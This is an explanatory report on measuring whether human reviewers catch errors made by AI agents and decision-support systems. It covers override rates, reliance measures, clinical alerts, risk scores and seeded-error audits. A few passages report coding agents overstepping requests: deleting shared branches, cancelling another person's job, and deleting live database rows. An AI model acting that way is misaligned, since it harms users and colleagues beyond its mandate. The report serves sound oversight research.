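The catch rate does not show whether the agent changed anyone's mind. If an employee approves a fraudulent claim that the agent proposed to pay, the agent may have persuaded them to drop a correct suspicion, or they might have approved it anyway. To tell which, the retailer needs to know what the employee would have decided alone.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures for this purpose. Both require people to answer before they see the advice.

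- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the correct answer.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Calculating them requires the person's first answer, because it determines which cases belong in each denominator.

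Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. People mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell to 69%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

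A deployer needs both measures, because a change that improves one may worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features. The explanations with examples also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both effect sizes were very uncertain, with ranges from about 1% or less to 25% or more.

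*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance to switch across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so people lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

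These results do not transfer easily to deployed agents, so they are only weak evidence that underuse is a bigger problem there than overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who commit to an answer first may become anchored to it. The refund employee sees the agent's proposal first and may become anchored to that instead. Schemmer and colleagues also selected the hotel reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time, a far higher error rate than the retailer would accept from an agent.

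The retailer could still use the procedure on a small random sample of claims by hiding the agent's proposal until the employee has recorded a decision. Suppose employees working alone are right about 85% of the time, their errors are unrelated to the agent's, and the retailer samples 300 claims a month. In B, about 36 of these would count towards relative AI reliance and 51 towards relative self-reliance. In A, where the agent is rarely wrong, only about eight would count towards relative self-reliance, so the retailer would need many months of samples to judge reliably whether employees resist bad proposals.

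Berger and colleagues suggest having the person and the AI judge every case independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, it needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, on top of a full human decision for every case.

### How far researchers agree on the measures

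Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe two approaches that most of their 22 experiments used, and a third, found in two experiments, based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

The approaches can classify the same event differently. Suppose an employee would have paid a fraudulent claim, the agent proposes to pay it, and the employee accepts. Under the simple four-outcome table, this is overreliance. Schemmer's measures exclude it because the employee and the agent agreed from the start. The simple table is more useful for the retailer's accounts, since the retailer loses the money whether or not the agent influenced the employee. The retailer needs Schemmer's measures to find out whether the agent is making employees' judgement worse.

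The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 of the experiments reported. Thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underuse. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's, and eight reported the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. When every decision is either an acceptance or an override, the agreement fraction is 100% minus the override rate. Like the override rate, neither fraction shows whether people agreed with the AI when they should have.

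The experiments were also unlike most deployments. Twenty of the 22 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Twenty used a procedure with two or more steps, and only four showed people the advice from the beginning (some experiments did both). Most tasks had a fixed right answer, and few experiments tracked how people's reliance changed as they gained experience or as the system changed. Raees and Papangelis list these as gaps in the research, and an employee who reviews an agent every day for a year works in the conditions that the experiments mostly left out. The definitions should transfer to deployed agents, but a deployer should not use the experiments' percentages as benchmarks.

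### Why the rate moves

The override rate can change without any change in how well people review. Suppose a new version of the agent in A makes 100 errors a month instead of 300, while the catch rate and false override rate stay the same. The override rate falls from 3% to 1.2%. A manager might conclude that employees had stopped paying attention, especially because override accuracy would also fall, from 90% to 75%. Accuracy falls because there are fewer errors to catch, so false overrides make up a larger share of all overrides.

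In reality, employees would probably change their behaviour too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly skilled agent and too little on a less skilled one. A fall in the override rate after an upgrade may therefore reflect a better agent, less careful employees or both. The retailer needs a fresh audit of accepted claims to tell which. If it introduces the new version gradually, it can randomly assign claims to the old and new versions during the same weeks. Both versions will then have about the same mix of claims and employees, so any difference in override rates comes from the versions and how employees respond to them.

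The override rate depends just as much on the mix of tasks. Suppose employees override 1% of proposals on late deliveries and 11% on suspected fraud, and fraud makes up 20% of claims. The overall rate is 3%. If December brings many more late deliveries and fraud falls to 5% of claims, the overall rate halves to 1.5% even though nobody has changed how they review. The overall rate can also stay the same when employees do change how they review. If fraud rose to 40% of claims and employees began overriding only 6% of those proposals, the overall rate would still be 3%.

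Changes in staff have similar effects. If half of a team's employees override 1% of proposals and the other half 5%, the team's rate is 3%, and it changes with who is on holiday. Comparing employees or teams is fair only if they receive similar claims. A senior employee who gets all the doubtful cases should override more than a new recruit who gets the simple ones.

A deployer should therefore calculate override rates separately by risk, agent version and team. Risk should reflect both the type of task and the cost of a mistake, because three escaped errors of £2,000 each cost the retailer more than 30 of £15 each. For teams, Young proposes measuring groups of at least 50 users and never scoring individuals, partly because individual scores would damage the trust needed to collect honest usage data. The retailer's Leeds and Bristol offices have only 40 employees between them, so with this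 minimum it could not report a separate rate for either.

The retailer can easily divide override rates in this way because the log already covers every reviewed claim. Audits are harder to divide. Three risk levels, two agent versions and four teams make 24 groups, so 300 audits would give each group only about 12 claims. The retailer would do better to audit high-risk claims heavily and a known random share of the rest, weight the results accordingly, and add audits in any group where the override rate changes sharply.

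## How often do people override deployed systems, and are they right?

Recorded override rates for deployed systems range from under 1% to over 95%. Hospital prescribers dismiss most of their software's warnings, while officials in Poland and Spain have accepted nearly every rating a computer gave them. Most of these systems are not agents, because they only give a warning or a score and leave the action to a person. But people have used them at work for years, and in some cases researchers later judged whether the overrides were right.

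### Prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of known dangers. If it finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy or an interaction with another of the patient's drugs, it shows an alert. The doctor accepts the alert by cancelling or changing the order, and overrides it by placing the order anyway.

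Prescribers override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated the override rate at 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and reported a rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

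A hospital can't predict its own figure from either average. The 2024 analysis reports an I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, of 100%. The 16 override rates therefore really did differ, and 90% is an average over very different situations.

How often prescribers were right varies even more. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covered 23 studies, many of which checked overrides against clinical criteria. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

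This spread arises partly because studies use different criteria for appropriateness. An override can be appropriate even when the alert was correct, for example if the prescriber gives the drug and monitors the patient as the alert recommends. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) used a stricter standard, counting an override of an interaction alert as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm, however rare that harm was. By this standard, none of the 15 interaction overrides it examined was appropriate. These appropriateness figures are therefore not quite the same as override accuracy, where an override is right only if the system was wrong.

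Appropriateness also depends on the type of alert. The 2020 review includes a study by Wong and colleagues of intensive care patients in 2016 and 2017:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Interaction between drugs | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |

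Prescribers overrode dose alerts and kidney alerts equally often, but their overrides of kidney alerts were twice as likely to be appropriate. They rarely overrode alerts about older patients, and were usually wrong when they did. The dose and older-patient percentages in the last column are rough estimates based on only a few dozen overrides each. A manager who saw only the override rates might have pressed prescribers to accept more kidney alerts, even though most of their overrides of those alerts were appropriate.

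When people override nearly every alert, most of their overrides can be right even though they miss most of the warnings that matter. In a study by Straichman and colleagues from the same review, prescribers overrode 96.2% of alerts, and the researchers judged 84.5% of those overrides appropriate. For every 1,000 alerts, prescribers therefore accepted 38 and inappropriately overrode about 149. Even if they were right to accept all 38, they heeded only about one in five of the 187 alerts they should have.

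Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review followed what happened to patients, and all five reported more harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides.

How researchers choose the overrides they check can also affect the result. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts, a high share for this type, and reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. However, the researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the 68.2% may not hold for their colleagues.

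People may still override alerts that are labelled severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the most severe category. Nearly half of these alerts concerned the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them, which suggests that most were acceptable. But pharmacists may recommend a change only when they expect it to matter, so this is a looser test than formally judging each override.

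The reasons people give for overriding alerts can help a deployer find bad alerts, but someone still has to check whether those reasons are true. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* studied cases in intensive care where prescribers picked "Inaccurate warning" from a menu of reasons. They picked it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. The researchers examined 93 of these and judged 61 appropriate, including 40 of 48 allergy overrides. In one case, a patient's record listed a reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which triggered an alert about a heart drug. But all 15 drug interaction alerts that prescribers called inaccurate were accurate.

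### Ratings that officials rarely change

Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change a profile, but they did so in only 0.6% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. If 5% of profiles were wrong, staff would have corrected at most 12% of the errors.

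Spain's VioGén system rates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a form about the case, and the software adds up the weighted answers to give one of five risk levels, each with its own protection measures. The officer then indicates whether they agree with the rating. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the Interior Ministry's book on the system, reports agreement of about 95%, citing 2014 work by Zurita.

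Other publications give the same figure but add little evidence. Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), an external audit, also cites Zurita. Martínez Cristóbal's *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026) reports that police changed about 5% of ratings, citing the audit. Officials repeated the 95% figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), and may have relied on newer data or on the same 2014 work. The ministry has replaced the forms since 2014, so the rate may have changed.

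The sources also disagree about whether officers can lower a rating. According to the ministry's book, an officer who disagrees with a rating can assign whatever level they consider appropriate and give reasons. According to Eticas, officers can only raise the level. If Eticas is right, the 5% consists entirely of increases, and the records would not show when officers thought a rating was too high.

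These figures don't show whether officers were right to agree. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm, according to ministry figures in The Star. Courts reviewed 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and 55 of the women had one of these two ratings. But a low rating does not mean no risk, and the two lowest levels covered 87% of active cases in 2021, according to figures in the Eticas audit. With so many women at those levels, many of the killings would fall there even if the system ranked cases fairly well. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

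Officers may agree with a rating because they think it is right or because disagreeing brings extra work and the risk of blame. Martínez Cristóbal argues that this work and risk matter a great deal. Police units are overloaded, and an officer who overrides a rating has to write a justification. If the officer's own judgement turns out badly, the officer takes the blame, whereas an error by the software counts as a fault in the protocol. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from documents and theories of how officials behave, and nobody measured what the officers were thinking.

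Catalonia's prison service uses a similar system, RisCanvi, to rate prisoners' risk of violence, escape and reoffending. Staff use the ratings when they propose prison leave or parole. The main published figures concern the algorithm's errors. According to Martínez Cristóbal, Dribia Data Research's audit, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found that the full assessment missed 72% of the prisoners who were at risk of violent reoffending, and a shorter screening version missed 84%. If staff rarely raise a rating, they will leave most of these errors uncorrected.

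*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi and argues that trained professionals should keep the power to overrule it. It cites research in which assessments were most accurate when professionals followed a structured method but could depart from the model's prediction. This is a good reason to allow overrides, but it does not show that prison staff override RisCanvi often or well.

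### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to send a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation, which they call screening it in. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what the workers did when a software fault caused them to see the wrong risk score. The fault gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether people can tell wrong outputs from right ones.

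The county introduced the scores in August 2016. Two statistical models use government records to estimate how likely each child is to be reported again or removed from home. The software converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score of any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or higher, the call also gets a "mandatory screen-in" label. A worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

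The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the models might score a family with a long child welfare history as if it had none. The county later discovered this, and the researchers recalculated what each score should have been. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

The fault created a natural experiment, a comparison that arose outside the researchers' control. They could not ethically have set it up themselves, because that would have meant showing call workers false scores about children who might be in danger. Normally, a worrying case gets a high score, so a worker who screens it in could be responding to the score or to the evidence behind it. With the fault, two calls could display the same score even though their correct scores differed. If workers simply followed the displayed score, they would screen in both kinds of call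 equally often.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether workers used the scores. They analysed 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those in which workers had no choice, such as reports that the law requires the county to investigate. Workers screened in about 45% of cases both before and after the county introduced the scores, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for. But they chose different cases afterwards, screening in 71% of the cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

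Workers sometimes went against wrong scores, especially scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of calls whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They screened in calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

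Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and overrode the label on the other 34%, even though this required a supervisor's approval. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time, so they were more likely to override a wrong label than a right one but still followed most of the wrong ones. At lower scores, overestimates had no such clear effect on workers' decisions.

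The investigations suggest the workers' corrections were useful. After a call is screened in, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls the workers closed, so those decisions can't be checked in the same way.

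In this study, a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the models would have produced with the right data. This is an important limit, because the corrected score could still have been wrong about the child.

It is also unclear from the data whether workers noticed that particular scores were wrong or just gave the scores little weight. A worker who relied mainly on the call and the family's records would have agreed more with the corrected score than with the faulty one, even without suspecting a fault, because the corrected score is based on those same records. The change in decisions after August 2016 does show that workers did not ignore the scores completely.

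De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline probably helped, though they could not test them separately. The workers could still see the original records, which were correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the scores existed. New workers might do worse. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand. The software also didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from opening the records themselves.

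Someone reviewing an agent's work may have none of these advantages. If the agent summarises a customer's history incorrectly and the refund employee sees only the summary, the employee has nothing to check it against. The hotline study is therefore good evidence that experienced people with independent information can correct some errors, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who see only what the agent shows them.

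### Judges who depart from risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that these scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges override them often, and there is little evidence on when this improves decisions.

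Judges could in principle do better than the score, because they see things it leaves out, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. They may also be swayed by things that predict little, such as the defendant's manner or their own tiredness. The scores leave plenty of room for improvement. One review of six tools used before trial found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to someone who does not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect tool 1.

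Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. These figures are estimates because nobody could observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The better judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Banning overrides would lose the good judgement of the 10%, but encouraging all judges to override more would probably make most judges' decisions worse.

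People sometimes override a system because they are also pursuing a goal it leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia and found that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. The score did not take this into account, and the overrides look like mistakes only if the sole aim is to prevent reoffending. A deployer should likewise check whether reviewers are overriding an agent because it has made an error or because its instructions leave out something the reviewers are supposed to consider.

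Other overrides may be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An overall override rate would not show this difference.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research from Maryland on errors people made in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The call workers in Allegheny County showed the opposite pattern and were better at correcting scores that were too low. Perhaps people notice errors more readily when they fear the consequences, such as leaving a child in danger or punishing someone too severely. These are only two settings, but they suggest checking separately how well reviewers catch scores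 that are too high and scores that are too low.

It is sometimes hard to say what would count as an override. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines judges' resistance to a sentencing tool that recommends only that they seek more information about people with low or high scores, usually through a report on the defendant. A judge could skip the report because they disagree with the score, already know enough or never looked at the score.

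### Why no override rate is good in itself

There is no established standard for how often people should accept automated advice. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* mentions a suggestion, based on expert opinion, that prescribers should accept at least 60% of alerts. In Wong's study, alerts about older patients would easily meet that threshold and kidney alerts would fall far short, although prescribers were usually right to override the kidney alerts. A hospital could reach 60% by removing useless alerts or by pressuring prescribers to accept them, and only the first would help patients. The right override rate depends on how often the system is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

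Alert override rates are an especially poor benchmark for agents, because dismissing an alert takes less work than accepting it, while overriding an agent takes more work than accepting its proposal. A prescriber who sees an alert has already chosen a drug and can keep that choice by dismissing the alert. Accepting the alert may mean finding another drug. The refund employee can accept the agent's proposal with one click, but overriding it means working out the right decision and perhaps explaining it. A programmer approving a coding agent's actions has the same incentive to accept. People in a hurry are therefore likely to override too many alerts and too few agent proposals.

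Override rates for alerts and agents also have different denominators. Alert software interrupts only when it detects a possible problem, so its override rate covers only the orders it flags. If it flags ten of every 100 orders and prescribers override nine of those alerts, the override rate is 90%, but they have rejected the software's assessment of only 9% of all orders. An agent's override rate usually covers all its reviewed work, including the easy cases it nearly always gets right.

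Overriding is harder still once the agent has acted. Dismissing an alert leaves nothing to repair, but reversing a refund means getting money back from a customer, and some actions can't be undone. A reviewer may notice a £5 overpayment and reasonably decide it isn't worth recovering. The retailer's log would then show an accepted payment, even though the reviewer knew it was wrong. The retailer should therefore report overrides of proposals separately from reversals of completed actions, and let employees record an error without having to reverse it.

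## Do people who approve an agent's work catch its errors?

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

That may be true, but a 97% approval rate is a 3% override rate, and it is ambiguous in the same way as the retailer's. Anthropic itself thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so users could approve 97% of them and still catch every bad one.

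The rate has also changed over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a rate of 93% in March. Users may have become less careful since then, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of prompts may have changed as users granted standing permissions for some commands.

The 39% shows that users do object to some of the agent's work, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. A prompt usually concerns one command in a task the user has already settled on. A plan sets out how the agent will do the whole task, so a user might reject it because they prefer another approach or have thought of something they forgot to ask for. Approving a plan can also replace many step-by-step approvals, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes, so users have more reason to read each plan. The two rates could therefore differ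 even if users read plans and prompts with equal care.

Some approval prompts don't contain the information a careful user would need to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. It looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. Users might not have prevented those problems even by reading the prompts closely.

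In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing what the agent showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may therefore come from habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, and that showing them a request does not ensure they understand it.

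Auditing reviewers' decisions afterwards can show how many errors they catch. So can planting known errors, called seeded errors, and recording what reviewers do with them.

### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything harmful.

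The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that the testers had rejected.

If the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic describes, the testers probably missed them because they weren't reading them, not because the commands were hard to judge. However, the exact catch rate may not apply to people at work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. They may have assumed that commands couldn't do real damage in a test environment, which would make approving them fairly reasonable. People working on their own projects also know which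 files matter.

Other differences could make real users do worse than the testers. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. An agent's real mistakes are also often less obvious than a planted command, because they look like sensible attempts to solve the user's problem.

The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect approval fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when it appeared may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when to show the command. It also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. Without that false override rate, we can't tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognising danger and how much from rejecting the occasional prompt regardless of its content.

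Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default in a product it sells, so it had a commercial reason to want manual review to do badly. That doesn't make the result wrong, and small design choices are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 13.6% to 89%. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers can miss obvious dangers, but a deployer should not rely on it heavily to estimate how many its own reviewers miss.

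Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Harmful actions do get through in sessions with manual approval, but the figures leave out any that users stopped, so they don't give a catch rate.

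### Checking without finding the error

People can check an agent's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the test didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functionality.

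Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, or 39%. They had nearly always done some checking beyond the required test. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Cases that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
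| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

The largest drop-off was between checking the agent's work at all and making a check relevant to the error. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have revealed this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

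Records of a reviewer's activity can therefore look reassuring even when the review had little chance of finding the error. The refund retailer's log might record that an employee opened the photographs and the order record, but not whether they compared the broken kettle in the photograph with the model the customer had bought.

Asking reviewers how confident they are would not help much in finding the errors they miss. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect unresolved. Programming skill predicted better whether they would fix a defect. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference.

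Whether participants fixed a defect depended even more on the defect than on their skill. They fixed 75% of the silent defects in the refund task but 8% in another task, so a different set of six tasks could easily have produced an overall figure far from 39%.

### Managers who review an "AI employee"

Some companies give their agents names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how well managers check the agents' work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 857 completed the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

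Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions, and finance managers received budgets. The documents were identical across three groups, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had drafted them, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the third that a human employee called Alex had.

Managers in the AI tool group caught about 41% of the errors in the documents they reviewed. The rate was less than half a percentage point lower when the author was called an AI employee, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

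The label did seem to matter among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed. In this subgroup, managers reviewing the "AI employee" scored about 16% lower on error detection than those reviewing the "AI tool". They seem to have treated checking as someone else's job. They were more likely to ask for another reviewer, by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%, even though an unnecessary request reduced their reward. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability for the documents to themselves and 8 more to the AI system.

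The 16% is often described as a drop in errors caught, but it refers to the F1 score. This score combines recall, the share of errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of their flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the subgroup, the F1 score fell by 0.069 from 0.44, a drop of 16%. Recall fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, so these managers caught about 19% fewer errors.

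Two press summaries from BCG, the consultancy that employs three of the paper's four authors, give a third figure. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) both report 18% fewer errors. Neither explains the 18%, and the figures in the March 2026 draft don't produce it. It might have come from a later analysis, but HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the July version of the paper still gives about 16%.

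More seriously, both BCG summaries and Fortune (2026) present the drop as a result for managers in general. One BCG summary puts the 18% next to the 9-point and 8-point shifts in accountability, which come from the subgroup, so the 18% probably does too. Krass correctly reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the overall differences were not statistically significant.

Even the subgroup result is tentative. Only 713 managers submitted reviewed documents, so if 23% of them belonged to the subgroup, it contained roughly 160 people divided among three labels. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), describes the planted errors and the three labels but doesn't mention this subgroup. Examining several subgroups and outcomes raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. In the paper's favour, the effect appeared in several related measures,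 and Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by AI use, industry or company size.

The low catch rate is better established than the effect of the label. Experienced managers reviewing the kinds of document they handled at work missed more than half of the planted errors, whatever the label. The time limit probably contributed, but many people who review an agent's work are also under time pressure.

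### Planting errors in a live queue

Deployers can run a similar test on their own reviewers during normal work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a fictional weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then reveals to the screener that the threat was fictional, whether or not they caught it. The airport learns how many of these threats its screeners catch, and the screeners get practice at spotting objects they almost never see.

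The refund retailer could add made-up claims to its queue, each with a proposal that is wrong in a known way. The test is only informative if the errors resemble those the agent makes. The best source of such errors is the retailer's audits of accepted claims, because these contain errors that a reviewer missed. If the agent once paid for a coat that the customer had returned under a different order number, the retailer can build a new claim with the same flaw and different details.

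Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar material for coding agents, from an internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code, and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. Another user asked for "my job" to be cancelled, and the agent chose the job with the closest name, which might have belonged to someone else. These actions are harder to spot than a command to erase a disk, because each is a plausible reading of the request. Real examples of an agent overstepping in this way are also scarce. Anthropic had only 52 when it tested its automated check.

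A collection of past errors contains only those that somebody noticed, and reviewers will probably do worse on the errors that nobody has found. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports that people who use agents also expect more severe failures to be harder to notice. This is an expectation, not a measurement, but it is a reason to include some severe errors with few outward signs.

The mix of seeded errors can change the measured catch rate as much as the reviewers do. Suppose employees catch 90% of seeded duplicate payments and 30% of seeded frauds. If the retailer plants equal numbers of each, the overall catch rate is 60%. But if audits show that 80% of the agent's real errors involve fraud and the rest are duplicate payments, the catch rate for that mix is (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 30%) = 42%. The retailer should report each type separately and weight the total by how common each type is in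 the audits.

A seed that a reviewer approves must not cause harm. Anthropic ensured this by changing what the tester saw but not the command itself. The retailer could attach a hidden marker to each false claim and have the payment system refuse marked claims. It should test this block before any employee sees a seed. It also has to stop emails to invented customers and keep seeds out of its sales figures, override rates and any data it uses to improve the agent. A defect planted in code needs particular care because other programmers may build on it. It is safest to plant the defect in a copy that nobody can release and to reveal it as soon as the reviewer decides.

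Staff should know that the tests exist, what they are for and who sees the results, but not which items are seeds. Secret tests could make employees feel that their employer is trying to trap them, and employees would probably find out about the tests anyway, since every missed seed leads to feedback. Disclosure will affect the results. After seeing their scores halfway through the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant suspected a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly. If the retailer plants a few seeds all year, any extra care becomes part of how employees normally work, whereas a single announced week of tests would measure only how they work during that week.

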